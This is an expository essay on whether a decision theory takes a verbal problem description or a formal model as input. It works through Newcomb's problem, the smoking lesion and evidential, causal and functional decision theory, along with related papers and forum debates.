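# Does a Decision Theory Take a Problem Description or a Formal Model as Its Input?

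## From a described situation to a chosen action

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, or anything else that chooses) should act when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. Most decision theorists accept some form of the rule that an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. To apply the rule, someone must first specify the available actions, the possible results of each, and how probable those results are. Writers disagree about whether this step is part of decision theory. Some think a theory starts from a finished mathematical model of the situation, while others think it starts from the situation as a person would describe it and includes building the model.

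Newcomb's problem shows how large the gap is between those two starting points. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A woman may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has forecast 99% of such choices correctly has already forecast hers. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and left it empty if the forecast was that she would take both. The contents of the boxes will not change now. Nozick wrote that almost everyone finds the right choice obvious, but that people split almost evenly over which it is.

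### Building the model

The paragraph above is a *problem description*, an account of a decision situation in ordinary language. A *formal model* of the same situation is a mathematical object that lists the acts, the possible states or outcomes, the probabilities, the utilities, and sometimes the causal relations. *Model construction* is the step from the description to the model.

The first pieces are easy to supply. An *act* is one of the options open to the agent, and here there are two, which the literature calls one-boxing and two-boxing. A *state* is a way the world might be in the respects that matter. The states in a model have to exclude one another and between them cover every possibility: here, the opaque box is full or it is empty. An act paired with a state specifies an *outcome*, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. *Utility* is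 a number for how much the agent values an outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, let dollars stand for utility, which gives this table:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The probabilities take more care. "99% correct" describes the predictor's record as a whole, whereas the calculation below needs two separate numbers: how likely the box is to be full if the woman takes one box, and how likely if she takes both. The usual choice is 0.99 and 0.01, which assumes that the predictor reads one-boxers and two-boxers equally well. The wording does not force this. Suppose that 99 people in 100 take one box, and that the predictor lazily forecasts one-boxing for everybody. The record would still be 99% correct, but two-boxers would find the million waiting for them as well.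 Nobody who tells the story means that. Ruling it out is still a piece of model construction, and so is leaving out the colour of the boxes and the woman's plans for the money. (The statistician Leonard Savage called a model trimmed in this way a "small world".)

### Three theories, two verdicts

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) weighs each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act. This is ordinary conditional probability: the probability of B given A is the probability of both together divided by the probability of A. For Newcomb's problem:

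- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So EDT yields one-boxing by a wide margin. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses an accuracy of 95% and gets 950,000 for one-boxing against 51,000 for two-boxing, but with these payoffs any accuracy above 50.05% gives the same verdict. The result does depend on how likely the woman thinks she is to take one box, which the story doesn't specify. If she is certain that she will take both, the probability of anything given one-boxing is zero divided by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore assume that her prior probability of one-boxing lies strictly between 0 and 1.

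*Causal decision theory* (CDT) weighs each outcome by the probability that the act would bring it about. The contents of the opaque box are already settled, so let *p* be the probability that it is full, whatever the woman now does:

- One box: *p* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 1,000,000*p*
- Both boxes: *p* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000 = 1,000,000*p* + 1,000

Two-boxing does better by exactly 1,000 for every value of *p*. The table shows that two-boxing is better without using any probabilities, since each entry in the lower row is larger than the one above it. Decision theorists therefore say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing.

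CDT can use a single *p* for both acts because its model also includes a *causal graph*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. In the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares draw for CDT, arrows run from the woman's predisposition to her act and to the prediction, from the prediction to the contents of the box, and from both the contents and the act to the outcome. An *intervention*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes with the operator *do*, sets one variable from outside. It removes the arrows that lead into that variable and recalculates only the variables downstream. Setting the act to "one box" therefore removes the arrow from the predisposition to the act. The contents of the box are not downstream of the act, so their probability doesn't change. Whether this graph fits the story is disputed. In *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, Wolpert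 and Benford (2010) argue that the informal story doesn't specify which of two incompatible networks it describes.

*Functional decision theory* (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, treats a choice as fixing the output of a decision function wherever that function is computed. A reliable predictor must have something like a working model of the woman's reasoning, so on this view the same function determines both her act and the prediction. In the graph, a node for the function's output replaces the predisposition, and FDT intervenes on that node instead of on the physical act. Because this changes the prediction along with the act, the box is full with probability 0.99 if the node is set to "one box" and 0.01 if it is set to "both boxes". The totals are again 990,000 and 11,000, so FDT recommends one-boxing.

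EDT and FDT agree here but disagree in the smoking lesion problem, which shows what a graph adds to a table of probabilities. In this problem, an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and, in 99% of cases, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth 1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares, following the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, point out that this problem has the same probability table as Newcomb's problem, with the variables renamed. An agent who applies EDT to that table refrains from smoking because of the same calculation that leads her to take one box. An agent who applies CDT or FDT smokes. The lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so intervening on the decision function does not change the probability of cancer. Since the probabilities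 are the same in both problems, FDT can distinguish them only by the graph, which someone has to draw.

### The two readings as functions

A little notation makes the disagreement easier to state. Let *r* be a *decision rule*, a function that takes a formal model and returns an act. Let *m* be model construction, a function that takes a problem description and returns a formal model. On the first reading, a decision theory is *r* and nothing more:

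*r* : models → acts

On the second reading it is a *complete procedure*, the two functions one after the other. Given a description *d*, it returns the act *r*(*m*(*d*)):

*r* ∘ *m* : descriptions → acts

The equations of Yudkowsky and Soares have the first form. They write EDT(*P*, *x*), CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) and FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*), where *P* is a probability distribution over the variables in the model, *G* is a graph and *x* is what the agent has observed. Each function returns the available act with the highest expected utility. EDT conditions *P* on the act, CDT intervenes on the act, and FDT intervenes on the output of the decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the equations take *P* and *G* as given. The EDT equation leaves open how the agent gets a consistent *P*. For CDT's graph, Pearl had worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Nobody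 had done the same for FDT's graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory.

Two years earlier, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) had set a target of the second form. They wanted a precise definition of a process that "takes a problem description and identifies the best available decision", and they found CDT underspecified by that standard. An accurate description of a machine would mention its transistors, and it is not obvious how to get from there to a graph in which "the agent's action" is a single node. If CDT is meant to be *r* ∘ *m*, this objection shows that *m* is missing, but it has little force if CDT is only *r*, because the graph is then given as input.

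Notation can also hide the need for *m*. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the usual formula for expected utility and allows its probabilities to depend on evidence *x*, "which could simply be the problem description". Conditioning on a description requires a distribution that already includes the description as one possible piece of evidence and links it to the acts and their results. Supplying that distribution does the same job as *m*, even though the formula makes the description look like a direct input.

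A third possible input, between a story and a finished model, is a *raw environment description*. It describes a world precisely, for instance as a computer program, but nobody has yet marked the acts or specified what would follow from each. Soares and Fallenstein have something like this in mind when they restate their target as a procedure that takes a description of an environment and of one agent inside it. Demski and Garrabrant give a small example in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The world consists of two programs, the agent A and a universe U. U runs A and returns 10 if A outputs 10 and 5 if A outputs 5.

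The code has none of the vagueness of ordinary language, and a human reader sees at once that A should output 10. Yet A is a fixed program with exactly one output. The two programs determine what will happen, but not what would happen if A, being the program it is, gave the other output. The reader gets around this by imagining other agents in A's place. Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who can do so has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, with a gap where the agent goes. In their view, that division is "most of the work".

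If we include the raw description, *m* has two steps. The first turns the story into a precise world, and the second turns that world into a model with acts and consequences marked. A theory could start before the first step, between the two, or after both. Some proposals are hard to place even with these three options. Soares and Fallenstein discuss an algorithm that takes as input the source code of an environment and of an agent, which sounds like a raw description. But the algorithm also needs a finite list of the agent's possible policies and a ranked list of outcomes, so its input already includes part of the model.

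### Where a bad verdict comes from

Whether a decision theory takes a description or a model as its input determines which objections count against it. Critics usually describe a situation, work out what the theory would have the agent do, and find the answer absurd. If the theory is *r* ∘ *m*, the absurd answer counts against it directly. If the theory is only *r*, a defender can reply that the critic used the wrong model. Yudkowsky and Soares rule out crude mismatches of this kind when they compare their three theories. They consider only agents whose models match their situation, since giving an agent a model of checkers when she is playing chess would reveal little about her skill at making decisions.

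Other cases are less clear-cut. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She takes "will pass" and "won't pass" as her states. If she studies, passing has a utility of 1 and failing −8. If she doesn't, passing has a utility of 5 and failing −2. Not studying is therefore better by 4 if she passes and by 6 if she fails, so it has the higher expected utility whenever the probability of passing is the same whether or not she studies. But not studying is bad advice if studying improves her chances enough, as when she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't.

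She can fix this in two ways. The first is to redraw the states so that they don't depend on what she does: she would pass either way, she would pass only by studying, or she would fail either way. If studying never turns a pass into a fail, her figures give these states probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Her original rule then gives 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying. The second, which the textbook works through, is to keep the original table and let the probability of passing vary with the act. The first repair changes *m* and the second changes *r*. Since both give the same values, the bad advice alone cannot show whether *m* or *r* was at fault.

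Newcomb's problem allows the same manoeuvre. We can replace the states "full" and "empty" with "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". On the usual assumption, these have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 whichever act the woman chooses. The plain formula with fixed probabilities, which favoured two-boxing with the original states, now gives 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two. Neither act dominates any more, because one-boxing is better when the predictor is right and two-boxing is better when the predictor is wrong.

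*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents the whole dispute between EDT and CDT in these terms. Both sides use the same formula for expected utility, but they disagree about whether the states must be probabilistically or causally independent of the acts. Each side thinks the other has made the student's mistake. On this account, the one-boxer and the two-boxer share *r* and disagree about *m*. In Yudkowsky and Soares's equations, they start from the same table of probabilities and apply different rules to it.

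## The case for formal models as the input

The main reason for identifying a decision theory with the rule *r* alone is that nobody can prove much about a function without knowing exactly what goes into it. A formal model fixes the acts, the probabilities and the utilities, so if two people reach different verdicts on the same model, they must be applying different rules. But two careful readers of a description of Newcomb's problem may build different models from it, so if their verdicts differ, the difference could come from their rules, their models or both.

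### Same shape, same verdict

A related argument, based on modularity, came up in a 2013 discussion of EDT on the internet forum LessWrong. One participant had claimed that the only way to solve a decision problem is to learn a causal model from data. Another replied that learning a model and using it to choose are separate jobs, and that there are good reasons to keep them apart. An algorithm that turns models into decisions should work on any model, so it should treat a causal chain labelled a → b → c exactly as it treats one labelled Drunk → Fall → Death.

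The same participant had studied decision analysis, the applied discipline of structuring practical choices, under a professor who also taught it to petroleum engineers. The professor soon learned to keep oil out of his examples, because if he asked the class to suppose that a well had a 40% chance of striking oil, an engineer would ask what kind of rock it was. The rock helps determine whether 40% is the right figure, but the professor was teaching what to do once you have a figure. His main example was instead choosing where to hold a party when it might rain.

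Suppose that drilling has a utility of 100 with probability 0.4 and −50 otherwise, while not drilling has a utility of 0. The expected utility of drilling is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (−50) = 10, so a rule that maximizes expected utility returns "drill". Now suppose that a host assigns a utility of 100 to a garden party in dry weather, −50 to one in the rain, and 0 to cancelling, and that the chance of dry weather is 0.4. The expected utility of the party is also 10, so the rule must return "hold the party".

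We can state the requirement exactly. Let *σ* be a relabelling, which gives every act, state and outcome in a model *M* a new name but leaves the probabilities, the utilities and any arrows as they were. Then

*r*(*σ*(*M*)) = *σ*(*r*(*M*))

In words, renaming everything and then applying the rule gives the same act, under its new name, as applying the rule first. (Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, rejects the modularity behind this requirement.)

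The answer to the engineer's question affects the decision only through the probability of oil. If that probability is *p*, drilling is worth 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 50, which is positive when *p* is above one third. If the rock turns out to be unpromising and the geologist lowers *p* to 0.3, drilling is worth −5 and the rule selects the other act. The rule has not changed, and it would give the same answer for a party with the same payoffs and a 30% chance of dry weather.

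If relabelling a model can't change the verdict, the model also has to contain everything that ought to affect the verdict. Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion share a probability table, so someone who thinks it right both to take one box and to smoke has to write the difference into the model, as Yudkowsky and Soares do with their graph. This requirement seems healthy, because without it a theorist could adjust the verdict to suit people's intuitions about boxes or cigarettes.

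### What a formal specification settles

In another forum debate, about what a decision problem is, one writer claimed that formally specifying a problem should remove most questions of interpretation. The writer conceded that a big question remains about how the formalization relates to real cases, or to the design of AI systems in practice. The other side thought this conceded too little, arguing that anyone who writes down a formal problem has already adopted some view of what decision problems are, and that the formalism cannot show that this view is correct.

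For finished models, the claim is true almost by definition. But a problem can be formal without being a finished model. The two programs in Demski and Garrabrant's example with the $5 and $10 bills are fully formal, yet they leave open what would follow if the agent's program gave its other output. The writer admitted something similar later in the debate: when a problem arrives as source code, it may not be obvious what would have followed from each act. The writer added that some problems come with a full statement of what would follow from each act, but the statement is clearly wrong. So the formal-model position requires an input that is not only precise but also has the acts and their consequences already marked correctly.

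### One format for two theories

The main difficulty is that rival theories need different kinds of model. In Yudkowsky and Soares's equations, EDT takes only a joint distribution (a probability for every combination of values of the variables). CDT and FDT also take a graph, but not the same graph. If each theory has its own kind of input, nobody can hold the model fixed while changing the rule, and the advantage claimed at the start is lost.

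Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, built a common format for EDT and CDT. They start with a format they attribute to Savage, in which the modeller supplies a probability distribution over the results of each act. This works well when the agent is separate from its environment, as a chess program is. In Newcomb's problem, however, it isn't clear which distribution to supply. The probabilities given the act lead to EDT's verdict and the probabilities given an intervention lead to CDT's, so the modeller would have to choose between EDT and CDT before applying the rule.

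Their own format adds a *hidden state*, *s*. This stands for facts that the agent cannot access but that may influence both its act *a* and its percept *e*, which is what the agent receives after acting. The model is a joint distribution with a fixed causal structure:

*P*(*s*, *a*, *e*) = *P*(*s*) × *P*(*a* | *s*) × *P*(*e* | *s*, *a*)

Both theories calculate the probability of a percept by averaging over the hidden states. They differ only in the weights:

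- EDT: *P*(*e* | *a*) = Σₛ *P*(*e* | *s*, *a*) × *P*(*s* | *a*)
- CDT: *P*(*e* | do(*a*)) = Σₛ *P*(*e* | *s*, *a*) × *P*(*s*)

For Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is "full" or "empty", with a prior probability of 0.5 each. If the box is full, the agent takes one box with probability 0.99. If it is empty, the agent takes both with probability 0.99. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the box is full given one-boxing is (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99. EDT uses these conditional probabilities and gets an expected payoff of 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two. CDT uses the prior of 0.5 for both acts and gets 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for two.

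Everitt and colleagues then let the agent act repeatedly, receiving a percept after each act, until the end of a fixed lifetime. EDT now splits into two theories, because the agent can condition on its next act alone or on its whole *policy*, its plan for what to do after every possible history. CDT does not split. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same probabilities for the next percept as intervening on the next act, because an intervention on a later act provides no evidence about the hidden state. It is hard to see how anyone could state or prove this theorem if decision theories took verbal problem descriptions as input.

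The format also lets us compare the theories' calculations side by side. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that charges it another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. An agent following either version of EDT refuses, since it expects $990,000 without the contract. A CDT agent signs, because it would otherwise take both boxes and expect $501,000. The contract makes one-boxing the better act, so the predictor fills the box and the agent is left with $700,000 after the fee.

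The two versions of EDT disagree in a story about a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent has a 50% chance of carrying it and can pay a doctor 4 for a guaranteed cure. Illness is as bad as losing 10. An agent who skips the doctor always meets a kitten if healthy but only 20% of the time if infected, and infected agents are more likely to pet it. An agent who conditions on the next act alone values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it pays. An agent who conditions on its whole policy also counts its plan not to pet any kitten as evidence of health, so it values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and doesn't pay.

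The −3.5 depends on a strange input, the probabilities assigned to a choice that has no effect. An infected agent who meets no kitten still has to make a second choice, and the model gives each option a probability of 0.5. If the planned option had a probability of 0.1 instead, the value of staying at home would be about −1.3. The modeller therefore has to forecast the agent's own behaviour, even where it has no effect. The format requires a nonzero probability for every act in every hidden state. The modeller must also supply the acts, the percepts and their probabilities, the utilities, the lifetime and a prior over the hidden states. Everitt and colleagues assume that all of this is accurate, since they are studying planning and not bad modelling.

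A harder choice is what to put in the hidden state. Suppose we give Newcomb's problem a single hidden state and treat the contents of the box as a matter of chance, so that the agent finds the million with probability 0.99 after one-boxing and 0.01 after two-boxing. Agents take each act as often as in the original model and get the same results at the same rates, so no record of their choices and winnings could distinguish the two models. But with only one hidden state, *P*(*s*) and *P*(*s* | *a*) are both 1. CDT's totals become 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, so an agent who applies it takes one box.

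Everitt and colleagues note this effect and say that the modeller must decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state. They describe finding a general principle for this decision as an open question. In Newcomb's problem, the right choice of hidden state looks obvious because the box is filled before the agent acts. But that information comes from the problem description, and it affects the rule's output only if the modeller includes it in the formal model.

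Their format has other limits. In its version of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the contents of the box to the act, although nothing in the story suggests that the contents influence the choice. The format also leaves out logical connections, such as the one between two agents that run the same source code, so it cannot represent FDT.

### Adding the policy to the graph

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) introduces a format that also covers FDT. In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable has an extra variable, its mechanism, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on the variables with arrows into it. The mechanism of the act is the agent's policy, and the mechanism of the prediction is the predictor's prediction method.

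For Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the policy to the act, and another from the policy to the predictor's mechanism, which in turn has an arrow to the prediction. The act and the prediction together determine the utility. Write *a* for the act, *π* for the policy, *x* for what the agent has observed, and E[*U* | …] for expected utility under the conditions after the bar. The three theories are then three calculations:

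- EDT: E[*U* | *a*, *x*]
- CDT: E[*U* | do(*a*), *x*]
- FDT: E[*U* | do(*π*)]

Conditioning on the act, intervening on the act, and intervening on the policy give the familiar verdicts on Newcomb's problem. Conditioning on the act gives evidence about the policy, and therefore about the prediction. Intervening on the act breaks the connection between the act and the prediction, while intervening on the policy preserves it.

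FDT's formula has no *x*, which matters when the agent can see into both boxes. In this *transparent* version, the predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full. An EDT or CDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, because the contents are no longer in doubt. The predictor usually foresees this, so such agents win $11,000 on average. FDT favours taking only the second box on seeing it full and both boxes on seeing it empty, a policy that wins $990,010 on average.

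MacDermott and colleagues call a theory *updateless* if it selects a policy without conditioning on the agent's observations, and *updateful* if it selects an act and does condition on them. EDT and CDT as usually defined are updateful, and FDT is updateless. Combining this distinction with the evidential, causal and functional approaches gives six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
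|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

As far as MacDermott and colleagues know, nobody had proposed updateful FDT before. They found it by filling in a gap in the grid, which would have been hard if the theories had been stated only as responses to particular stories.

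The graphs can also reveal a contradiction in a story. Some tellings of the transparent version have the predictor fill the box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take one box, without adding "on seeing it full". An agent who takes one box only when the second box is empty would then make every prediction wrong, which contradicts the premise that the predictor is reliable. In the graph, the contradiction appears as a loop, because the prediction and the act depend on each other. Causal graphs of this kind cannot contain loops. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by making accurate predictions depend on the agent's policy instead of its act. A reader could easily miss the contradiction in the story, but anyone who tries to draw the graph will find it. This is good evidence for the value of exact inputs, though the benefit comes from building the model.

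The last column of the table shows that the format is less neutral than the list of formulas suggests. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Here the opponent is a twin with the same source code. One way to intervene on the agent's policy is to change the physical result of compiling this agent's copy of the code. The twin's policy stays the same, and the graph shows the shared code as a common cause of both policies. Another way is to suppose that the code compiles differently everywhere. The graph then has an arrow from the agent's policy to the twin's.

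MacDermott and colleagues call the first kind of causality physical and the second logical. Updateless CDT and FDT use the same formula, E[*U* | do(*π*)]. An agent defects under updateless CDT and cooperates under FDT only because the modeller drew a physical graph for one and a logical graph for the other. The modeller therefore needs to know which theory a mechanised graph is for, so we can't hold the model fixed across all six theories.

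The theories also differ in how an agent could get the numbers. For EDT, MacDermott and colleagues suggest observing similar agents in the same situation and recording what they see, do and receive. Similarity is a demanding condition. In the 2013 discussion, a defender of EDT complained that critics applied EDT to records of people who chose by some other method, although an EDT agent in the same situation might not fit those records. For CDT, an experimenter could randomly assign acts to similar agents, provided that a Newcomb-style predictor could not foresee the assignments. Updateless CDT would need random assignment of policies. For FDT, MacDermott and colleagues knew of no way, even in principle, to learn the effects of a logical intervention, a gap that Yudkowsky and Soares had already acknowledged. MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT as a probable substitute, since it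 requires no interventions.

### Who builds the model

An obvious objection is that if a decision theory is only a function from models to acts, it gives no advice about any real case. The woman in front of the two boxes has no table or graph, and neither do people planning a party under a cloudy sky. *Decision Theory with the Magic Parts Highlighted* describes the step from such a party to a decision tree as one that "requires magic". Ilya Shpitser, who works on causal inference, has demanded an algorithm that takes stories as its input.

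Defenders of the formal-model view can reply that somebody else does the modelling. Workers in optimization already divide the labour in this way. *The universal modeling framework*, a guide to decisions made over time, adopts the maxim "model first, then solve". Its modeller begins with three questions, to be answered in English: how to measure performance, what kinds of decision there are to make, and where the uncertainty comes from. The answers then guide the construction of a model with five parts:

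- the state variables, which hold what the decision-maker knows and believes
- the decision variables
- the information that arrives from outside between decisions
- the way one state leads to the next
- the objective

The search for a good policy begins only once these are available. Decision analysts describe their work similarly. *5 Axioms of Decision Making*, part of a sequence by the forum writer Vaniver, divides decision analysis into abstracting a real situation to mathematics and then working through the mathematics.

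On this reply, *r* alone is not enough for complete advice about a real case, just as a shopkeeper cannot work out how much stock she has from arithmetic alone. The discipline as a whole can still provide advice, because it includes people who are good at *m*. Those people can also use the rule before they finish. In the drilling example, it implies that the geologist needs to find only whether the probability of oil is above one third, not its exact value. If the probability is above one third for every plausible kind of rock, the engineer's question makes no difference to the decision.

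The division is practical for wells and parties because the modeller and the decision-maker don't have to agree on a decision theory. The weather doesn't depend on anyone's prediction of whether the host will go ahead, so the modeller can supply one probability of rain and leave the rest to the decision rule. In Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, the modeller has to decide what counts as a hidden state or what it means to intervene on a policy, and those decisions can reverse the rule's recommendation. Soares and Fallenstein allow that building a causal graph with the agent's act as a single node may be a fine expedient for practical decision-making, but they doubt that it lets CDT identify the best act. Having a specialist draw the graph doesn't remove that doubt unless the specialist has some standard for drawing it correctly.

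## The case for problem descriptions as the input

Shpitser made his demand in the comments on *The Dilemma* (2008), Yudkowsky's blog post about the interpretation of quantum physics. When the conversation turned to decision theory, Shpitser mentioned a talk he had given at Oxford on why it is a bad idea to base other theories on EDT. He worried that EDT's supporters underestimated *confounding*, in which a hidden common cause makes two things go together although neither causes the other. But his invitation to any of them to explain the best version of EDT to him remained open, and someone who had tried before without success tried again.

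This defender began with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. AIXI's equations contain no causal analysis, but some of the programs among its hypotheses do causal analysis, and with enough data AIXI would come to rely on those. An EDT agent with a broad enough prior could learn about causes in the same way. Since nobody has time to evaluate every possible program, the defender suggested putting the usual causal conclusions into the prior by hand. One such conclusion is that similar interventions on similar subjects will probably have similar effects. The defender admitted that even this was extremely impractical, and that people do something much more reasonable in real life.

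Shpitser found this too high-level. He had a list of problems with accompanying data and wanted to know which act the defender would choose in each. He wrote that an uncomputable construct was not a serious competitor because the aim was to build agents that act well. The defender then described the more reasonable method, using their earlier example of whether to give a drug treatment to a patient with HIV. The defender would use Pearl's causal analysis and some common sense to derive a probability distribution over the actual situation, then choose the act with the highest conditional expected utility. Shpitser replied that he now understood the position. The defender disagreed, saying Shpitser had wrongly concluded that anyone who uses causal analysis must secretly be using CDT. A user of CDT would start from the same analysis and common sense, but would derive a causal graph from them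 and choose the act with the highest expected utility under an intervention.

Shpitser then set out three conditions. The philosophical literature presents decision problems through examples, such as Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. He therefore wanted something that

- (a) the defender could write down and he could follow step by step,
- (b) takes these examples as input, and
- (c) produces an act as output.

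He wrote that a method without (a) isn't really an algorithm, one without (b) doesn't address the problems that people in the literature are struggling with, and one without (c) doesn't answer the question. He complained that in all their discussions the defender had never written down such a method, whereas he could easily write down his own.

The defender answered with a causal graph for Newcomb's problem, noting that it represented the agent's actual situation and not related historical data. Given the graph, the defender could write each rule in one line. Both rules maximize expected utility, with CDT using *P*(payoff | do(*A*), observations) and EDT using *P*(payoff | *A*, observations). "That's the easy part," the defender wrote, and asked whether Shpitser wanted an algorithm that turns a verbal description of Newcomb's problem into that graph. If so, the defender added, Shpitser probably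 knew better how to do it.

The defender had written down *r* for both theories but had given the value of *m* for only one description. That is much less than giving *m*, because a graph for Newcomb's problem doesn't show how to draw the graph for another story. But Shpitser's own method may also lack *m*. In *All of IlyaShpitser's Comments + Replies*, he recalls a talk on how to use causal graphs to solve Newcomb-type problems, and somebody has to supply those graphs. If (b) means that the input is the story in words, the usual form of CDT fails it as well.

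Taken literally, the three conditions are also too easy to meet. Someone could write a list, "Newcomb's problem: take one box; smoking lesion: smoke", and so on for every example in the literature. Shpitser could follow the list step by step, its inputs are the examples, and its outputs are acts. Nobody would call it a decision theory, since it gives no advice about a story that isn't on it. Shpitser presumably wanted something that works on new stories too, which requires a general *m*.

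### Verdicts on stories

Shpitser was right about how philosophers work. Vassend (2022) observes that most of the debate between EDT and CDT has been about which theory gets the "right verdict" in various scenarios. The debate about FDT is similar. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* introduces the motivation for FDT with stories. In one, Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy can blackmail him. She knows he would lose more by exposing her than by paying, so it is in her interest to blackmail him. If she knew he was irrational enough to expose her anyway, she would leave him alone.

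This practice suggests an argument for the second reading, on which a decision theory is *r* ∘ *m*. Philosophers reject a theory when it implies that someone in a story should do something absurd. If the theory were only a function from formal models to acts, it would have no implications for the story, and much of the literature would rest on a mistake. It seems better to conclude that the theories apply to stories.

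One of Soares and Fallenstein's objections to EDT shows what such a verdict tests. An artificial agent that trades shares assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is known to be honest can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, and finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher asks the agent for $100 million in exactly two cases: if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The researcher explains the whole arrangement in the request.

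Suppose the agent receives the request and applies EDT. Given that it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million; given that it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. An agent that would pay gets the request whenever there is no scandal, so it loses an average of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse loses money only when there is a scandal, for an average of 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million.

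Paying looks like a bad verdict, and Soares and Fallenstein count it against EDT. But the calculation assumes that the options are acts, and that the agent chooses whether to pay after reading the request. Suppose instead that the options are plans, evaluated before any request arrives. The same formula, with ordinary conditional probabilities, gives −100.2 for the plan to pay and −0.6 for the plan to refuse, so the agent plans to refuse. (MacDermott and colleagues would call this updateless EDT.) A critic can say that we have changed the theory, and a defender can say that we have changed only the model. The story doesn't settle which of them is right, because it doesn't specify whether the options are acts or plans.

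In the smoking lesion problem, a smaller change is enough to reverse the verdict. The usual telling leaves out how the lesion leads people to smoke. If it does so only by producing an urge that the agent can feel, a model would include the urge as something she has already observed. Once she knows whether she has the urge, her smoking provides no further evidence about the lesion, so she can smoke under EDT. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*. Soares and Fallenstein mention Ellery Eells's version, which requires the agent to have enough self-knowledge, and they offer the scandal story as a case where the defence fails. There, the researcher's request depends on a perfect prediction of the act itself, not on an urge that leads to it.

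When a defender of a decision theory finds a model that fits the story and avoids the bad verdict, a critic responds with a stricter story that excludes the model. Each round makes the story more like a formal model. This work would be unnecessary if only the rule mattered, but critics wouldn't have needed to add so much to the story if it had been a sufficient input from the start.

These examples weaken the argument from practice. As in the example of the student and the exam, a bad verdict alone doesn't show whether the rule or the model is at fault. When everyone builds the same model, as they usually do without noticing, they can reasonably blame the rule, but they have tested it together with a model that nobody stated. Physics students also apply Newton's laws to word problems, and a student who gets a sledge's speed wrong by leaving out friction hasn't refuted Newton. The laws have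 implications for the sledge only once someone has listed the forces on it.

The comparison with physics fails in one respect, which favours taking problem descriptions as the input. A physicist who isn't sure about friction can go to a real slope and measure it. Newcomb's problem exists only as a story, so two philosophers who disagree about whether the boxes' contents depend on the choice in the relevant sense have no boxes to inspect. They need principles for getting from stories to models, and decision theory is a natural place to look for them.

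A more cautious way to use stories is to write the model down first. Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, claims that EDT and CDT fail systematically on such problems "when formulated using Bayesian networks", which are graphs with probabilities attached. Altair's alternative, timeless decision theory, is meant to win consistently on them. Because the claim is limited to problems formulated this way, a reader who would have drawn different networks can accept that EDT and CDT fail on Altair's networks without concluding that they fail on the stories.

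### An exact input with nothing marked

Ordinary language causes part of this trouble, and we can remove that part without supplying a finished model. For example, Soares and Fallenstein's ideal procedure would start from a description of an environment and of one agent inside it. Even if that description were complete, down to every transistor, the procedure would still have to work out which actions the agent could take and what would happen if it took each one.

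Soares and Fallenstein accept that nobody could run such a procedure. They want a definition of the best decision because, they argue, anyone who can't say in theory what it means to find that decision is probably not ready to design methods that look for it in practice. Shpitser wanted something he could follow step by step, which this definition doesn't give him, and he had already dismissed uncomputable constructs.

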